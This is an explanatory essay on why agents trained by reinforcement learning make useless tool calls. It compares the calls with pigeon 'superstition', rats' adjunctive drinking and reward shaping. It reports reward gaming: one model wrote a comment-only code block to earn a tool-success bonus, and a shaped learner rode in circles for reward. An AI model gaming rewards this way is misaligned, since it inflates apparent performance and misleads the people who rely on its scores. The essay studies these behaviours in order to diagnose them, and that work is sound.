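# Leftover Tool-Use Habits in Language Agents Trained by Reinforcement

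## How reinforcement learning shapes an agent's tool calls

A language agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine, a web browser or a code interpreter and reading what they return before it answers. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Agents trained this way sometimes call tools that contribute nothing to their answers.

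*CodeDance* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the log of one unnecessary tool call. A model that reads images had used up its turns on a question, and the surrounding software had prompted it to answer directly and run no more code. The model gave the correct answer, 5, but then wrote a block of Python containing only one comment line, which began "No code needed for this task". The scoring program, which rewarded successful tool calls as well as right answers, recorded a tool success rate of 1.0 and a total score of 1.8.

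Animal psychologists have names for two kinds of useless behavior that develop around rewards. Superstition is behavior that became stronger because a reward happened to follow it, though the reward did not depend on it. B. F. Skinner used the word for the rituals of pigeons fed on a timer. Adjunctive behavior is excessive behavior produced by a schedule of food that does not depend on it, such as the heavy drinking John Falk observed in rats. An agent's useless tool calls may also have a simpler explanation, that the developers rewarded tool calls and the agent learned to make them. The comment-only block of code looks like an example of this. Other cases are harder to classify and require some knowledge of how the training works.

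### What the agent produces

The model only writes text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses the next token and, through a series of tokens, its next action. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the training as a loop in which the agent observes a state, picks an action according to its policy, receives a reward, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time.

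A tool call is a stretch of the model's text in an agreed format. In *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a query between opening and closing search tags, or a program between two Python tags. Software outside the model detects the tags, runs the search or program, and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model does not have to use the result. As Yang and colleagues point out, an agent can run a search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so a test that checks only final answers will miss the useless call.

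A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the question to the final answer. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) break an image-reading agent's rollout into a repeating cycle of thought, action and observation. The action may be a tool call, more reasoning or the final answer, so a rollout can contain many tool calls or none. Zhang (2026) reports in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that agents' rollouts commonly run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and that in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

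### From a score to a change in the policy

Most of the agents discussed below learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to reduce the computing resources needed for training. GRPO removes the critic, a second model that estimates how much reward to expect, and instead compares the model's attempts with one another.

The training program takes a question and samples a group of rollouts from the current policy, often eight. They differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. The program then gives each rollout a reward r, in the simplest case 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. From these rewards it computes each rollout's advantage:

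A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. A rollout's tokens become more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and a larger advantage produces a larger change. The program then samples from the updated policy on other questions.

Suppose two rollouts out of eight are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.46, so each right rollout gets an advantage of about +1.62 and each wrong one about −0.54. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run in which all eight rollouts failed in 3,285 of the 8,192 question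 groups, or about 40%.

### One score for every token

Standard GRPO computes one advantage for the whole rollout and applies it to every token the model wrote, whether the token belongs to a decisive search, a pointless search or the final answer. Text returned by a search engine is exempt because the model did not write it. Zhang calls this uniform credit a crude approximation that works tolerably for short rollouts and gets worse as they lengthen. For example, dozens of correct actions can receive the same penalty as the one wrong tool call that preceded them at the third turn. The opposite case matters more for useless calls, because when the answer is right, training strengthens the steps that did not help along with those that did.

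A useless step does not necessarily become more common. Take the group with two right rollouts and six wrong ones, and suppose that half of each kind contain a repeated search. The pushes on repeating a search then add up to 1.62 − 3 × 0.54, or zero. If by chance both right rollouts and three wrong ones contain a repeated search, the sum is 2 × 1.62 − 3 × 0.54, or +1.62, and the policy shifts toward repeating searches. These chance effects tend to cancel over many groups, though nothing pulls the policy back after a chance shift unless the step lowers the reward. A useless step that regularly occurs alongside useful ones tends to become more common, because the pushes on it keep adding up in the same direction.

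Wang and colleagues measured how often search agents repeat a query. In a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), 23.86% of episodes contained a duplicate query before reinforcement learning and 42.40% did after GRPO training that rewarded only correct answers. Part of that rise could come from searching more, since the average number of searches per episode rose from 2.28 to the permitted maximum of three. But a version trained with their own method, which gives no extra credit for a search that returns no new document, also made three searches per episode and had a duplicate rate of 24.84%. The way training assigns credit therefore seems responsible for much of the repetition. In a 7-billion-parameter model, however, the duplicate rate stayed below 8.5% under every training method they tried.

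An accidental case shows more clearly that an agent can be rewarded without help from its tool. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, examined a training set of 9,000 questions and found that for 3,321 of them, the agent's copy of Wikipedia lacked the documents containing the evidence. An agent trained only on whether its answers were correct still got 1,697 of these questions right at least once, probably in large part from memory. For 831 of them, every rollout in the group was right, so the advantages were zero and training on them did no harm. The other 866 groups contained both right and wrong rollouts, so training reinforced the searches in the right ones, even though those searches could not have found the evidence.

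### Paying for the result or for the steps

The rewards described so far are outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result. According to *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026), their weakness is that feedback arrives only at the endpoint and so does not direct the agent's attention to how it calls tools. A process reward is a score for an intermediate step, such as a search that finds a relevant document. A process reward given simply for calling a tool is a tool bonus.

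Developers add process rewards partly because success is sparse. On hard questions, every rollout in a group may fail, and scoring intermediate progress makes it possible to distinguish one failure from another. The other reason is that a model may hardly ever try the tool. If no rollout in a group contains a tool call, comparing rollouts within the group cannot show that a call would have helped. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an image-reading model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one call per question throughout. Kim and colleagues took a model that could already zoom into parts of an image and trained it further on questions about three-dimensional space, with correctness as the only reward. The share of rollouts with a zoom fell from about 20% to about 2% while accuracy rose. Developers who want an agent that "thinks with images" often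 try to prevent this decline by giving extra reward to rollouts that both answer correctly and contain at least one tool call.

Process rewards do not reliably produce better agents. Zhao and colleagues compared one outcome-based method with three that assign credit step by step, and found that the outcome-based method had the highest average accuracy in three of five settings.

Nor does an outcome reward reliably prevent useless calls. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, tracked a 7-billion-parameter model as it learned to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The reward was for correct answers only, and the number of tool-call turns per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. Their explanation is a short piece of decision theory. Let R be the reward for a correct answer and λ the price that training puts on effort. Calling the tool is the better choice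 whenever

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ / R) × extra cost of the call

An outcome reward sets λ to zero, which makes the right-hand side zero, so even a call that raises the chance of success by one in ten thousand is worth making. On this account, the excess calls are a correct response to a reward that does not penalize them. Some experimental evidence supports this account. When Zeng and colleagues continued the training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers, the average number of turns fell from 6.83 to 2.77.

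The same kind of reward reduced tool use in the image agent and increased it in the mathematics agent. The inequality may explain this difference. A Python interpreter can help a great deal with competition mathematics, so calls are correlated with success. Zooming seems to have mattered little for the spatial questions. When Kim and colleagues banned the tool from the start of training, final accuracy was only 1.1 percentage points lower. That would explain why calls did not increase, but not quite why they disappeared. For the disappearance, Kim and colleagues offer only the hypothesis that training favors the shorter path to an answer.

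### Contingency and extinction

The central concept in the animal experiments is contingency, the degree to which a reward depends on an action rather than merely following it. Contingency is strong when a rat gets food only if it presses a lever, and absent when the rat gets food every minute whatever it does, even if it happens to press the lever just before each delivery. *The New Associationism* (2026), which compares deep learning with associationist psychology, identifies reinforcement learning as the closest machine counterpart of operant conditioning, the form of learning in which the consequences of actions change how often they occur. Given this comparison, it is natural to ask about contingency in agents too.

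One can define a tool call's effect on reward by an experiment that returns the agent to its exact state before the call, has it make the call in one branch and do something else in the other, and compares the average rewards. Zhang formalizes this comparison and also proves that, without it, if some hidden fact influences what the agent does, a log of texts, actions and rewards can be equally consistent with the action having helped and with its having hurt. Reading even a great many transcripts may therefore not settle whether a reward depended on a call.

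A tool call can also earn reward on one kind of task and be useless on another. Yang and colleagues trained an agent on factual questions, for which web search was useful, and on mathematics problems. They added a tag resembling a web-index label to every factual question, though the tag carried no information about whether a search was necessary. On school mathematics problems, the trained agent searched the web 0.9% of the time without the tag and 40.1% of the time with it. Searching had earned reward on the factual questions during training, and the tag then triggered searches on problems where they were no use. Each condition rests on a single training run, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but two similar cues also increased needless searching, by up to about 20 percentage points.

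Extinction refers both to stopping the reward for a learned response and to the response's subsequent decline. In an animal, the response declines because the animal keeps learning. An agent in ordinary use has fixed parameters, so ending the reward changes nothing by itself, and the nearest equivalent of extinction is further training without the reward. Even then, removing a bonus for tool calls only stops encouraging them. If a call neither raises nor lowers the remaining reward, training does not consistently discourage it.

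### Three questions for every case

These ideas supply three questions to put to any suspicious tool call:

1. Did the reward depend on the act?
2. Does the act affect the result?
3. Does the act persist once the reward stops?

If the reward depended on the tool call, the agent learned the behavior that was rewarded, even if the result looks silly. If the reward did not depend on the call, the behavior could be superstition or adjunctive behavior. Superstition requires accidental pairings of an act and a reward, but a reward schedule can produce adjunctive behavior without them.

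A decorative tool call is one whose returned result has no effect on the agent's answer. One can test for this by withholding or altering the result and checking whether the answer changes. Whether the agent needed the tool is a separate question, usually measured by tool-free accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly without tools. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) reports that most of the tool calls it examined in image-reading agents were made on questions that a reference model without tools already answered correctly. Those calls were mostly unnecessary, but some of them may still have affected the answer.

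A behavior is a vestigial habit if training once strengthened it and it persists after its reward or its use has ended. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* describes a possible case. After a first stage of training that rewarded tool use, the model continued to make three to five calls per question through a second stage that gave no bonus for tool use. The calls may still have been useful, though, because the second stage rewarded correct answers and so would have reinforced calls that helped produce them.

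The log shows that the reward depended on the comment-only block of Python, and that the block could not affect the answer because the model had already written the 5. It doesn't show whether the model would have kept writing such blocks without the bonus, because the bonus was still in force.

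## Pigeons and rats fed on a timer

The terms superstition and adjunctive behavior come from experiments in which hungry animals were fed at intervals and did things that were not required to get the food. Each term implies an explanation for this behavior, and later experimenters challenged both explanations. How well the idea of superstition has held up for pigeons therefore matters to anyone who wants to apply the term to an agent's useless tool call.

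### Skinner's accidental rewards

Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) starts from the idea that reinforcement, the strengthening of behavior by a reward, requires only that the reward follow the behavior closely. If so, food delivered by a clock should strengthen whatever the animal happens to be doing at the time. Skinner kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put them in a cage for a few minutes a day. Regardless of what the bird did, a clock swung a food hopper into reach, usually every 15 seconds, and held it there for five seconds.

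Six of the eight birds developed an act so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted it. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. None of these acts had been noticeable before the feedings began.

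Skinner explained the birds' habits by a feedback loop. A bird happens to be doing something when the hopper appears, and the food makes it a little more likely to do the same thing again. It is then more likely to be doing that when the hopper next appears, which strengthens the act further. Unrewarded repetitions weaken the act, so it grows only if food strengthens it more than they weaken it. Short intervals help because they leave less time for unrewarded repetitions. A pigeon's behavior is also fairly uniform just after it has eaten and more varied later, so two feedings in quick succession tend to follow the same act. One minute was much less effective than 15 seconds, although Skinner could stretch the interval to two minutes for one bird once its act was established.

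The longest record comes from a bird fed once a minute. The bird first turned its head sharply to the left, and over many hours this movement grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. Skinner put the bird on a device that recorded each step, then switched off the feeding timer. The bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it slowed to few or no hops in 10 or 15 minutes. When Skinner restarted the timer, the first feeding increased the hopping slightly, the second increased it more, and the bird soon returned to its old rate. After a second extinction, however, the bird started walking around the cage when the feedings resumed, and the hop never reappeared. This fits Skinner's theory, since chance would decide which act the first new feeding followed.

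Skinner compared the birds to people with rituals for changing their luck at cards. By calling the birds' behavior superstition, he was also claiming that accidental pairings with a reward had built it up. Seeing an animal do something useless while it is fed on a timer doesn't establish that. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, lists what Skinner's short report leaves out, including the number of sessions, how the acts were identified, and how close in time each act came to the food. The last omission is the most serious because Skinner's explanation depends entirely on that timing.

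### What the pigeons did second by second

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, made the record of behavior that had been missing. They used six pigeons and three feeding schedules. Two schedules delivered food whatever the bird did, one every 12 seconds and the other at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. The third, response-dependent schedule delivered food for the first peck at a lit key once 12 seconds had passed since the last feeding. An observer pressed buttons to log 16 kinds of activity, so the experimenters could calculate how likely each was at every second after food.

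The birds' behavior settled into two parts. The terminal response, as Staddon and Simmelhag called it, began about 6 to 8 seconds after food on the 12-second timer and usually continued until the next feeding. In all four birds on that timer, it eventually became pecking at the wall that held the food hopper. The interim activities, such as turning in quarter circles, flapping the wings or pecking the floor, came earlier in the interval. They varied more from bird to bird and rarely occurred close to the arrival of food. Each bird did its activities in a fixed order, though it might leave one out.

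Making the food depend on pecking changed the pigeons' behavior little. One bird, moved directly from the 12-second timer to the response-dependent schedule, showed nearly the same pattern on both. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the requirement mainly determined where the pigeon pecked, and had less influence on whether or how it pecked. This similarity is consistent with Skinner's view that only the timing of the reward mattered, but the way the pecking began counts against his account.

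Bird 49 had never been in an experiment before. According to Steele, during its first seven sessions it spent more than 90% of the last two seconds before food with its head in the hopper opening. By Skinner's reasoning, food should have strengthened this act, since food repeatedly followed it. In the eighth session, the bird largely stopped doing this and pecked at the wall instead, although it had not pecked in the earlier sessions. Three of the four birds on the timers mainly kept their heads in the hopper at first and later stopped.

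Staddon and Simmelhag thought a form of Pavlovian learning called stimulus substitution explained most of this better. In stimulus substitution, a signal that predicts food comes to evoke the behavior that food itself evokes. Pigeons peck at food, and on a timer the passage of time is the signal. The irregular schedule allowed a test of this because it had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds long. A bird that had not been fed by the 13th second could not be fed before the 21st, and two of the birds pecked less during part of that gap. One of them went back to turning in circles. But Staddon and Simmelhag said that stimulus substitution was inadequate as a universal account. It does not explain, for example, why the birds pecked at the wall instead of at the feeder.

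They explained the interim activities by the low probability of food just after a feeding. An animal in the wild has several needs, and it does well to attend to another of them when no food is coming. On this view, pigeons have evolved to switch activities at such moments, and the laboratory timer triggers the switch even when there is nothing else useful to do.

Skinner was not persuaded by Staddon and Simmelhag's challenge. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* page quotes him as later saying that accidental reward offers "some of the best evidence of the power of operant conditioning", and that this was possibly why people like them had challenged it.

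### Habits the animals brought with them

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested accidental reinforcement and stimulus substitution against their own proposal that frequent food brings out food-seeking patterns pigeons already have. In their first experiment, they fed four birds every 15 seconds in a chamber large enough to show where the birds chose to go. All four did nearly the same thing. They often circled away after eating, then returned to the hopper wall and bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts or scratched at it until the food came. This wall-directed behavior appeared within the first two sessions, and none of the birds pecked the wall.

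That result is hard to explain with either older theory. Chance pairings should have produced different acts in different birds, and stimulus substitution should have produced pecking. Timberlake and Lucas then changed the relation between acts and food in four ways, each time with four birds.

| What the experimenters did | What accidental reinforcement predicts | What the birds did |
|---|---|---|
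| Trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn, then started the timer | The trained act persists, because food often follows it | The trained acts faded and wall-directed behavior replaced them |
| Withheld all food for 12 sessions, then restarted the timer | New acts appear | The same wall-directed behavior returned |
| Gave food for staying near the hopper | Wall-directed behavior clearly increases | It showed no consistent increase |
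| Withheld food if the bird stayed near the hopper | Wall-directed behavior fails to develop | All four birds developed it at first; one kept it up and three shifted toward other familiar patterns |

The experiment with pretrained birds seems the most informative. These birds were already pecking or turning at a high rate when food began to arrive on a timer, so food must often have followed those acts by accident, yet the acts declined. Rewards that depended on behavior had some effect, but less than one would expect if much weaker accidental pairings had created the behavior.

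Earlier experimenters had found that pigeons trained to peck a lighted key for food kept pecking when food later arrived whether or not they pecked. This is the closest pigeon example of a leftover habit, since training had strengthened an act that was no longer required. One explanation is that accidental pairings of pecking and food maintained the habit. Timberlake and Lucas thought it more likely that long training had made key pecking part of the bird's natural food-getting behavior, which frequent food and a visible target continued to evoke. They conceded that they could not rule out some role for accidental pairings in maintaining behavior.

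Timberlake and Lucas also had trouble getting the pecking that Staddon and Simmelhag had seen. With 50 sessions of training, two of four birds came to peck in about 20% of the observations. One of four pigeons from a different strain pecked persistently. Timberlake and Lucas suspected that strain explained part of the discrepancy, but it can't explain all of it, because the four birds that Staddon and Simmelhag fed on timers were White Carneaux, like most of Timberlake and Lucas's birds. Length of training may have mattered more.

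In a final experiment, Timberlake and Lucas moved the hopper to the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds now circled it with their heads toward the ground, much as foraging pigeons do. The other two still spent time stepping and bobbing at a wall, which is harder to explain as foraging. Timberlake and Lucas noted that this resembled the way young pigeons beg for food, but left its function open. They were more confident that the circling was foraging. Pigeons find seeds in scattered patches, so searching nearby after a mouthful makes sense, and pigeons that receive water on a timer do not circle away. If that is right, even an interim activity can be related to the reward, contrary to what Staddon and Simmelhag had supposed.

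Breland and Breland (1961), in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, had already seen natural habits of this kind in their business training animals for zoos, shop displays and television. They had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. One exhibit required a chicken only to stand on a platform for about 15 seconds. More than half the chickens scratched at the platform while they waited, and the Brelands turned this into a "dancing chicken" act. A bird might make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour day. The Brelands acknowledged that Skinner's theory could conceivably explain the dancing.

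That explanation could not account for the Brelands' other animals. They taught a raccoon to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box for food. When the task required two coins, the raccoon spent seconds or minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank". They did this briskly at first, but over several weeks they began to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not get enough to eat. Making the pigs hungrier did not help. The Brelands used the term "instinctive drift" for this shift from learned behavior toward the species' instinctive ways of getting food, even when it delays or prevents the reward.

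Accidental reinforcement is a poor explanation of the pigs' behavior, because each toss of the coin delayed their food. The unnecessary tossing came from the species' history and became more frequent despite the delay. Language models also start reinforcement learning with habits from earlier training on human text and worked examples. A useless tool call that becomes more frequent may therefore have a source other than the rewards.

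### Rats that drank between pellets

In 1961 John Falk reported that hungry rats he had trained to press a bar for food pellets all drank far more than they needed during the sessions. The pellets became available at irregular intervals averaging one minute. The rats had not been deprived of water, and the food did not depend on drinking.

Rats vary a great deal in how much they drink. *Behavioral domains in compulsive rats* divides the animals into low and high drinkers. In the last five days of a 20-session experiment, the low drinkers averaged about 4.4 milliliters of water and 853 licks, and the high drinkers 15.1 milliliters and 2,935 licks. In a similar experiment, reported in *The development of compulsive coping behavior depends on dorsolateral striatum dopamine-dependent mechanisms*, some rats did not develop the habit at all, even though it is the standard example of adjunctive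 behavior.

Falk rejected Skinner's theory. According to *Making Animals Alcoholic*, a history of laboratory models of addiction, Falk's rats drank immediately after a pellet arrived, not just before the next one, so the drinking came too early for the next pellet to reward it by accident. He turned instead to the displacement activities that Niko Tinbergen had described in wild animals, such as birds that break off a fight to preen themselves. In Falk's version, when something interrupts a strongly motivated animal while it is eating, the animal does something else.

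Falk later coined the term adjunctive behavior for excessive acts that intermittent rewards produce even though the rewards do not depend on them. These acts usually follow a reward, when another is unlikely to come soon. Drawing on work by Falk and others, Staddon and Simmelhag add that the acts take some time to develop and require something suitable in the cage. Depending on what is available, an animal may drink, run in a wheel, chew wood shavings or attack a neighbor. It will even learn a new response to get the chance to do so. Staddon and Simmelhag regarded their pigeons' interim activities as the same phenomenon in a cage without water.

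The drinking depends on both the schedule and the reward. *Adjunctive behavior is not entirely dead, it just changed its name!* (López-Tolsa and Pellón, 2024) reports that it typically develops when rewards are between 10 and 120 seconds apart. In a 1977 experiment whose abstract appears on the Behaviorist Book Club website, nine rats drank excessively when they worked for pellets and stopped immediately when electrical stimulation of the brain replaced the food. The stimulation was rewarding enough to keep the rats pressing the lever, but it did not produce the drinking on any schedule the experimenters tried.

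### Does the food reinforce the drinking after all?

Peter Killeen and Ricardo Pellón argued in 2013 that adjunctive acts are ordinary reinforced behavior. Their argument depends on loosening one of Skinner's assumptions, that a reward acts mainly on whatever comes just before it. They proposed that a pellet strengthens everything the animal did since the previous pellet, by an amount that falls off exponentially with the delay:

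strengthening ∝ e^(−kd)

Here d is the time between the act and the food, and k sets how fast the food's effect on the act fades with that time. Suppose, for illustration, that the effect halves every 10 seconds. A lever press 5 seconds before the food then gets about 71% of the full effect, and a lick 50 seconds before it gets about 3%. Even a small effect can build a habit if it recurs at every feeding and little else competes for that part of the interval. The acts nearest the food, such as pressing the lever or checking the food tray, strengthen fastest. Because acts compete for time, these push the drinking back to the start of the interval, where Falk found it.

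*Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* (López-Tolsa and Pellón, 2025) presents the supporting evidence. Like lever pressing, drinking responds to the frequency, quality and quantity of the food, and experimenters can strengthen or punish it. In one experiment, rats received a pellet every 90 seconds, but every 10 licks brought it forward by 20 seconds. A second group received pellets at the same times but could not influence them. The rats that controlled the food licked about four times as much. In another experiment, each pellet required 20 licks followed by a 30-second delay, and the rats in control reached about 40 licks a minute, compared with 10 for their partners. Food can evidently strengthen drinking even after a delay of about half a minute.

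Drinking can also decrease when it delays food. In *Some Effects of Lick-contingent Delays on the Development of Schedule-induced Polydipsia* (1980), a pellet came every minute if the rat did not lick, but licking postponed the pellet. Delays of a minute or more disrupted the development of the habit.

These experiments show that food can control drinking when drinking affects food. They do not establish that food created the drinking in Falk's rats, where it had no such effect. The comparison with the partner rats is even some evidence against that explanation. When pellets came only about every two minutes, the partners hardly developed the drinking habit, although their drinking could still be paired with food by accident. Killeen and Pellón could reply that such pairings were too few and too distant to have much effect.

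How the habit begins should help decide the matter. If accidental pairings create it, rats should first drink fairly close to the next pellet and later drink earlier in the interval. López-Tolsa and Pellón report some support for this. In rats fed every 30 seconds for 60 trials a day, the first lick initially came about 22 seconds after food, or 8 seconds before the next pellet, and later settled at about 10 seconds after food. But each group had only five rats, and in the group given 30 trials a day, the first lick was already at 16 seconds when training began. *Licking Response Distributions Associated with the Acquisition of Schedule-Induced Polydipsia* (1973) describes a rat whose licks were evenly spread at first and became concentrated just after the pellet within a single session, before it began to drink more. Under the simplest version of the reinforcement theory, drinking should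 increase while it is still close to the coming food. However, this was one rat, and neither result settles much.

Falk's objection about the timing is also somewhat weaker now. In *Effect of Schedule-Induced Behavior on Responses of Spontaneously Hypertensive and Wistar–Kyoto Rats*, rats pressed a lever and then, on some trials, had to wait for their food. On those trials they drank during the wait and not after eating, so drinking evidently does not always come just after food.

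The main alternative to reinforcement is induction, the idea that a reward directly brings out certain kinds of behavior without first strengthening them through past pairings. Baum (2012), in *Rethinking Reinforcement*, argues for a general account based on induction and calls reinforcement "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect". One of López-Tolsa and Pellón's experiments gives induction some support. Their rats had learned to press a lever for food available every 15 seconds, and drank while they waited. On occasional trials, the food did not come for 45 seconds. The rats kept pressing past the usual time, slowed down, and did not drink regularly again until after another pellet. A pellet therefore seems to restart the sequence. López-Tolsa and Pellón accept that rewards can both reinforce and induce behavior, and their 2024 essay describes the choice between the two explanations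 as still quite open.

If Killeen and Pellón are right, the rats' drinking increased because rewards happened to follow it, though they did not depend on it. That is the definition of superstition, so superstitious and induced behavior would become one category, with pigeons and rats differing mainly in how long the reward took to arrive. If the drinking was induced instead, the categories remain separate, and Timberlake and Lucas's experiments would suggest that many of the pigeons Skinner called superstitious were also showing induced behavior.

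### Keeping time by moving

An act that does not affect whether food arrives may still be useful to the animal, possibly as a way to keep time. On a schedule where the first lever press after a fixed interval earns food, earlier presses are wasted effort. A rat that drinks for a fairly constant time before turning to the lever can use the drinking to judge roughly when to press.

López-Tolsa and Pellón report that on such schedules, when a rat stopped drinking determined when it began to press. Compared with rats that had not developed the drinking habit, the drinkers started pressing later when the interval was 15 or 30 seconds and earlier when it was 60. Starting later saves effort, but starting earlier adds wasted presses, so this is better evidence that drinking influences timing than that it improves timing. In another task, a light stayed on for either 10 or 40 seconds, and the rat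 had to choose the lever that matched the duration. The rats drank for about the first 20 seconds and then moved to the food tray, so they would have been at the water spout when a short light ended and at the tray when a long one ended. They could have chosen the correct lever from their position alone. To show that they did, researchers would have to remove the water and see whether the rats' choices got worse.

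Artificial agents offer a clearer case. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval Timing in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained simulated agents to observe an interval and then wait for the same length of time before responding. Some agents had a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, while others had a feedforward network, which reacts only to the current image. The feedforward agents also learned the task, moving their gaze in a regular path while they waited so that the view at each moment indicated how much time had passed. Without memory, they could not have tracked the time if the view had stayed the same.

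Correct timing, and therefore the reward, depended on those movements, so they were neither superstitious nor useless. The task did not explicitly require them, though, and an observer might have taken them for a nervous habit. A language agent is somewhat similar because it reads back its own earlier text. Even if a tool's result has no effect on the answer, writing the call could influence what the agent writes next. Detecting this influence would require removing the call as well as altering the result.

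These behaviors aren't necessarily useful either. Some researchers regard the rats' drinking as a way of coping with stress, and *The development of compulsive coping behaviour is associated with a downregulation* treats it as relieving anxiety. But other behavior that intermittent feeding seems to produce is harmful. Rats that are fed for one hour a day and have a running wheel for the other 23 run so much that they lose weight rapidly, and López-Tolsa and Pellón note that they can die if the experiment continues.

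### Telling superstition from adjunctive behavior

Both ideas concern useless-looking acts on which the reward does not depend, so a description of the act is not enough to choose between them. An act induced by the schedule should develop even without accidental pairings between the act and the reward, whereas a superstition should not.

The easiest evidence to collect is a record of behavior before the rewards start. Skinner watched his birds in the cage before the timed feedings began, and so did Staddon and Simmelhag. The equivalent for an agent is to count its tool calls before reinforcement learning. An act that was already common may need no new explanation, though the Brelands' pigs show that an old tendency can take weeks to emerge.

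One can then train several learners in the same way. Chance pairings will differ between them, so superstitions should differ too, and each learner should adopt an act that reward happened to follow early in its training. An induced act should be much the same in all of them. Skinner emphasized how much his pigeons' behavior varied, while Timberlake and Lucas found that their pigeons behaved alike. Uniformity does not prove that an act was induced, however, because if all the learners begin with a strong tendency toward one act, accidental rewards will tend to reinforce that act in all of them. Timberlake and Lucas recognized this possibility and regarded it as untestable in their birds.

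A stronger test changes the pairings but not the schedule, which is hard to do with animals. Postponing food after a lick prevents close pairings, but it also punishes licking and makes food less frequent. Feeding a partner rat at the same moments preserves the schedule, but the partner still experiences accidental pairings. With an agent trained by GRPO, an experimenter could control the pairings directly by training only on groups in which the suspicious call appears in the same proportion of high-scoring and low-scoring rollouts. The updates that raise and lower the call's probability would roughly cancel, as in the repeated-search example, so a superstition should stop growing. If the call kept becoming more common, accidental pairing could not be the reason, though a side effect of strengthening some other behavior still might be.

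The opposite test changes the schedule and keeps the pairings of act and reward as similar as possible. Induced drinking depends on the spacing of the pellets and on the kind of reward, as the brain-stimulation experiment showed. A superstition should depend on spacing mainly because spacing affects how often and how closely rewards follow the act.

The timing of the act relative to the reward convinced Falk, but that evidence has little bearing on agents trained by standard GRPO. The training program computes the reward after the rollout ends, and the model never reads the score. No event inside the rollout corresponds to the pellet, so nothing can trigger behavior the way the pellet helps trigger drinking. A literal counterpart of adjunctive behavior would need a signal the agent can perceive, such as a message that a test has passed, followed by a period when further success is unlikely.

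Accidental reinforcement carries over more easily. Rewarding rollouts at random, as experimenters have done with some language models, closely resembles Skinner's feeding of pigeons on a timer. An important difference is that food reinforces a pigeon's act only if the two occur fairly close in time, whereas GRPO spreads credit evenly over the rollout. When the answer is correct, a pointless search at the third turn receives as much credit as the sentence that states the answer.

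## Rewards for intermediate steps: the bicycle that rode in circles

When developers reward an agent for calling a tool, the reward depends on what the agent does, whereas Skinner's pigeons got food on a timer regardless of what they did. Reinforcement learning researchers developed the theory for this situation in the late 1990s, partly to explain why learners rewarded for intermediate steps sometimes kept repeating those steps and neglected the task. In one of the best-known cases, the learner rode a bicycle in circles.

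### Why riding in circles paid

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. A learner rewarded only on arrival may wander for a very long time before it first succeeds, so they borrowed shaping from behavioral psychology, in which a trainer rewards rough approximations to the desired act. In their first experiments, they rewarded the cyclist for riding toward the goal, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

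The reward function did not penalize riding away from the goal. A bicycle riding in a circle heads toward the goal for about half of each lap. It earned the reward on that half, lost nothing on the other half, and ended up where it could earn the same reward again. Riding straight to the goal would have earned reward faster until the bicycle arrived, so circling may not have been the best possible policy. But circling still earned reward, and the agent did not have to find a distant goal to get it.

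*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a small numerical example. A bicycle moves along a row of four places, with the goal just beyond the last. The step into the goal earns 100 and every other step earns −1. With an added bonus of 3 for each step forward between the places, such a step yields +2 and a step back yields −1, so a round trip yields +1 and leaves the bicycle where it was. If there is no time limit and later rewards count as much as early ones, the bicycle can always earn more by making another round trip before reaching the goal.

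Subtracting 3 for each step back solves the problem. A round trip then yields 2 − 4 = −2, which is only the usual penalty for two steps.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. Whenever the learner moves from a state s to a state s', add this to its reward:

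F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. The theorem is that adding the reward does not change which policies are best.

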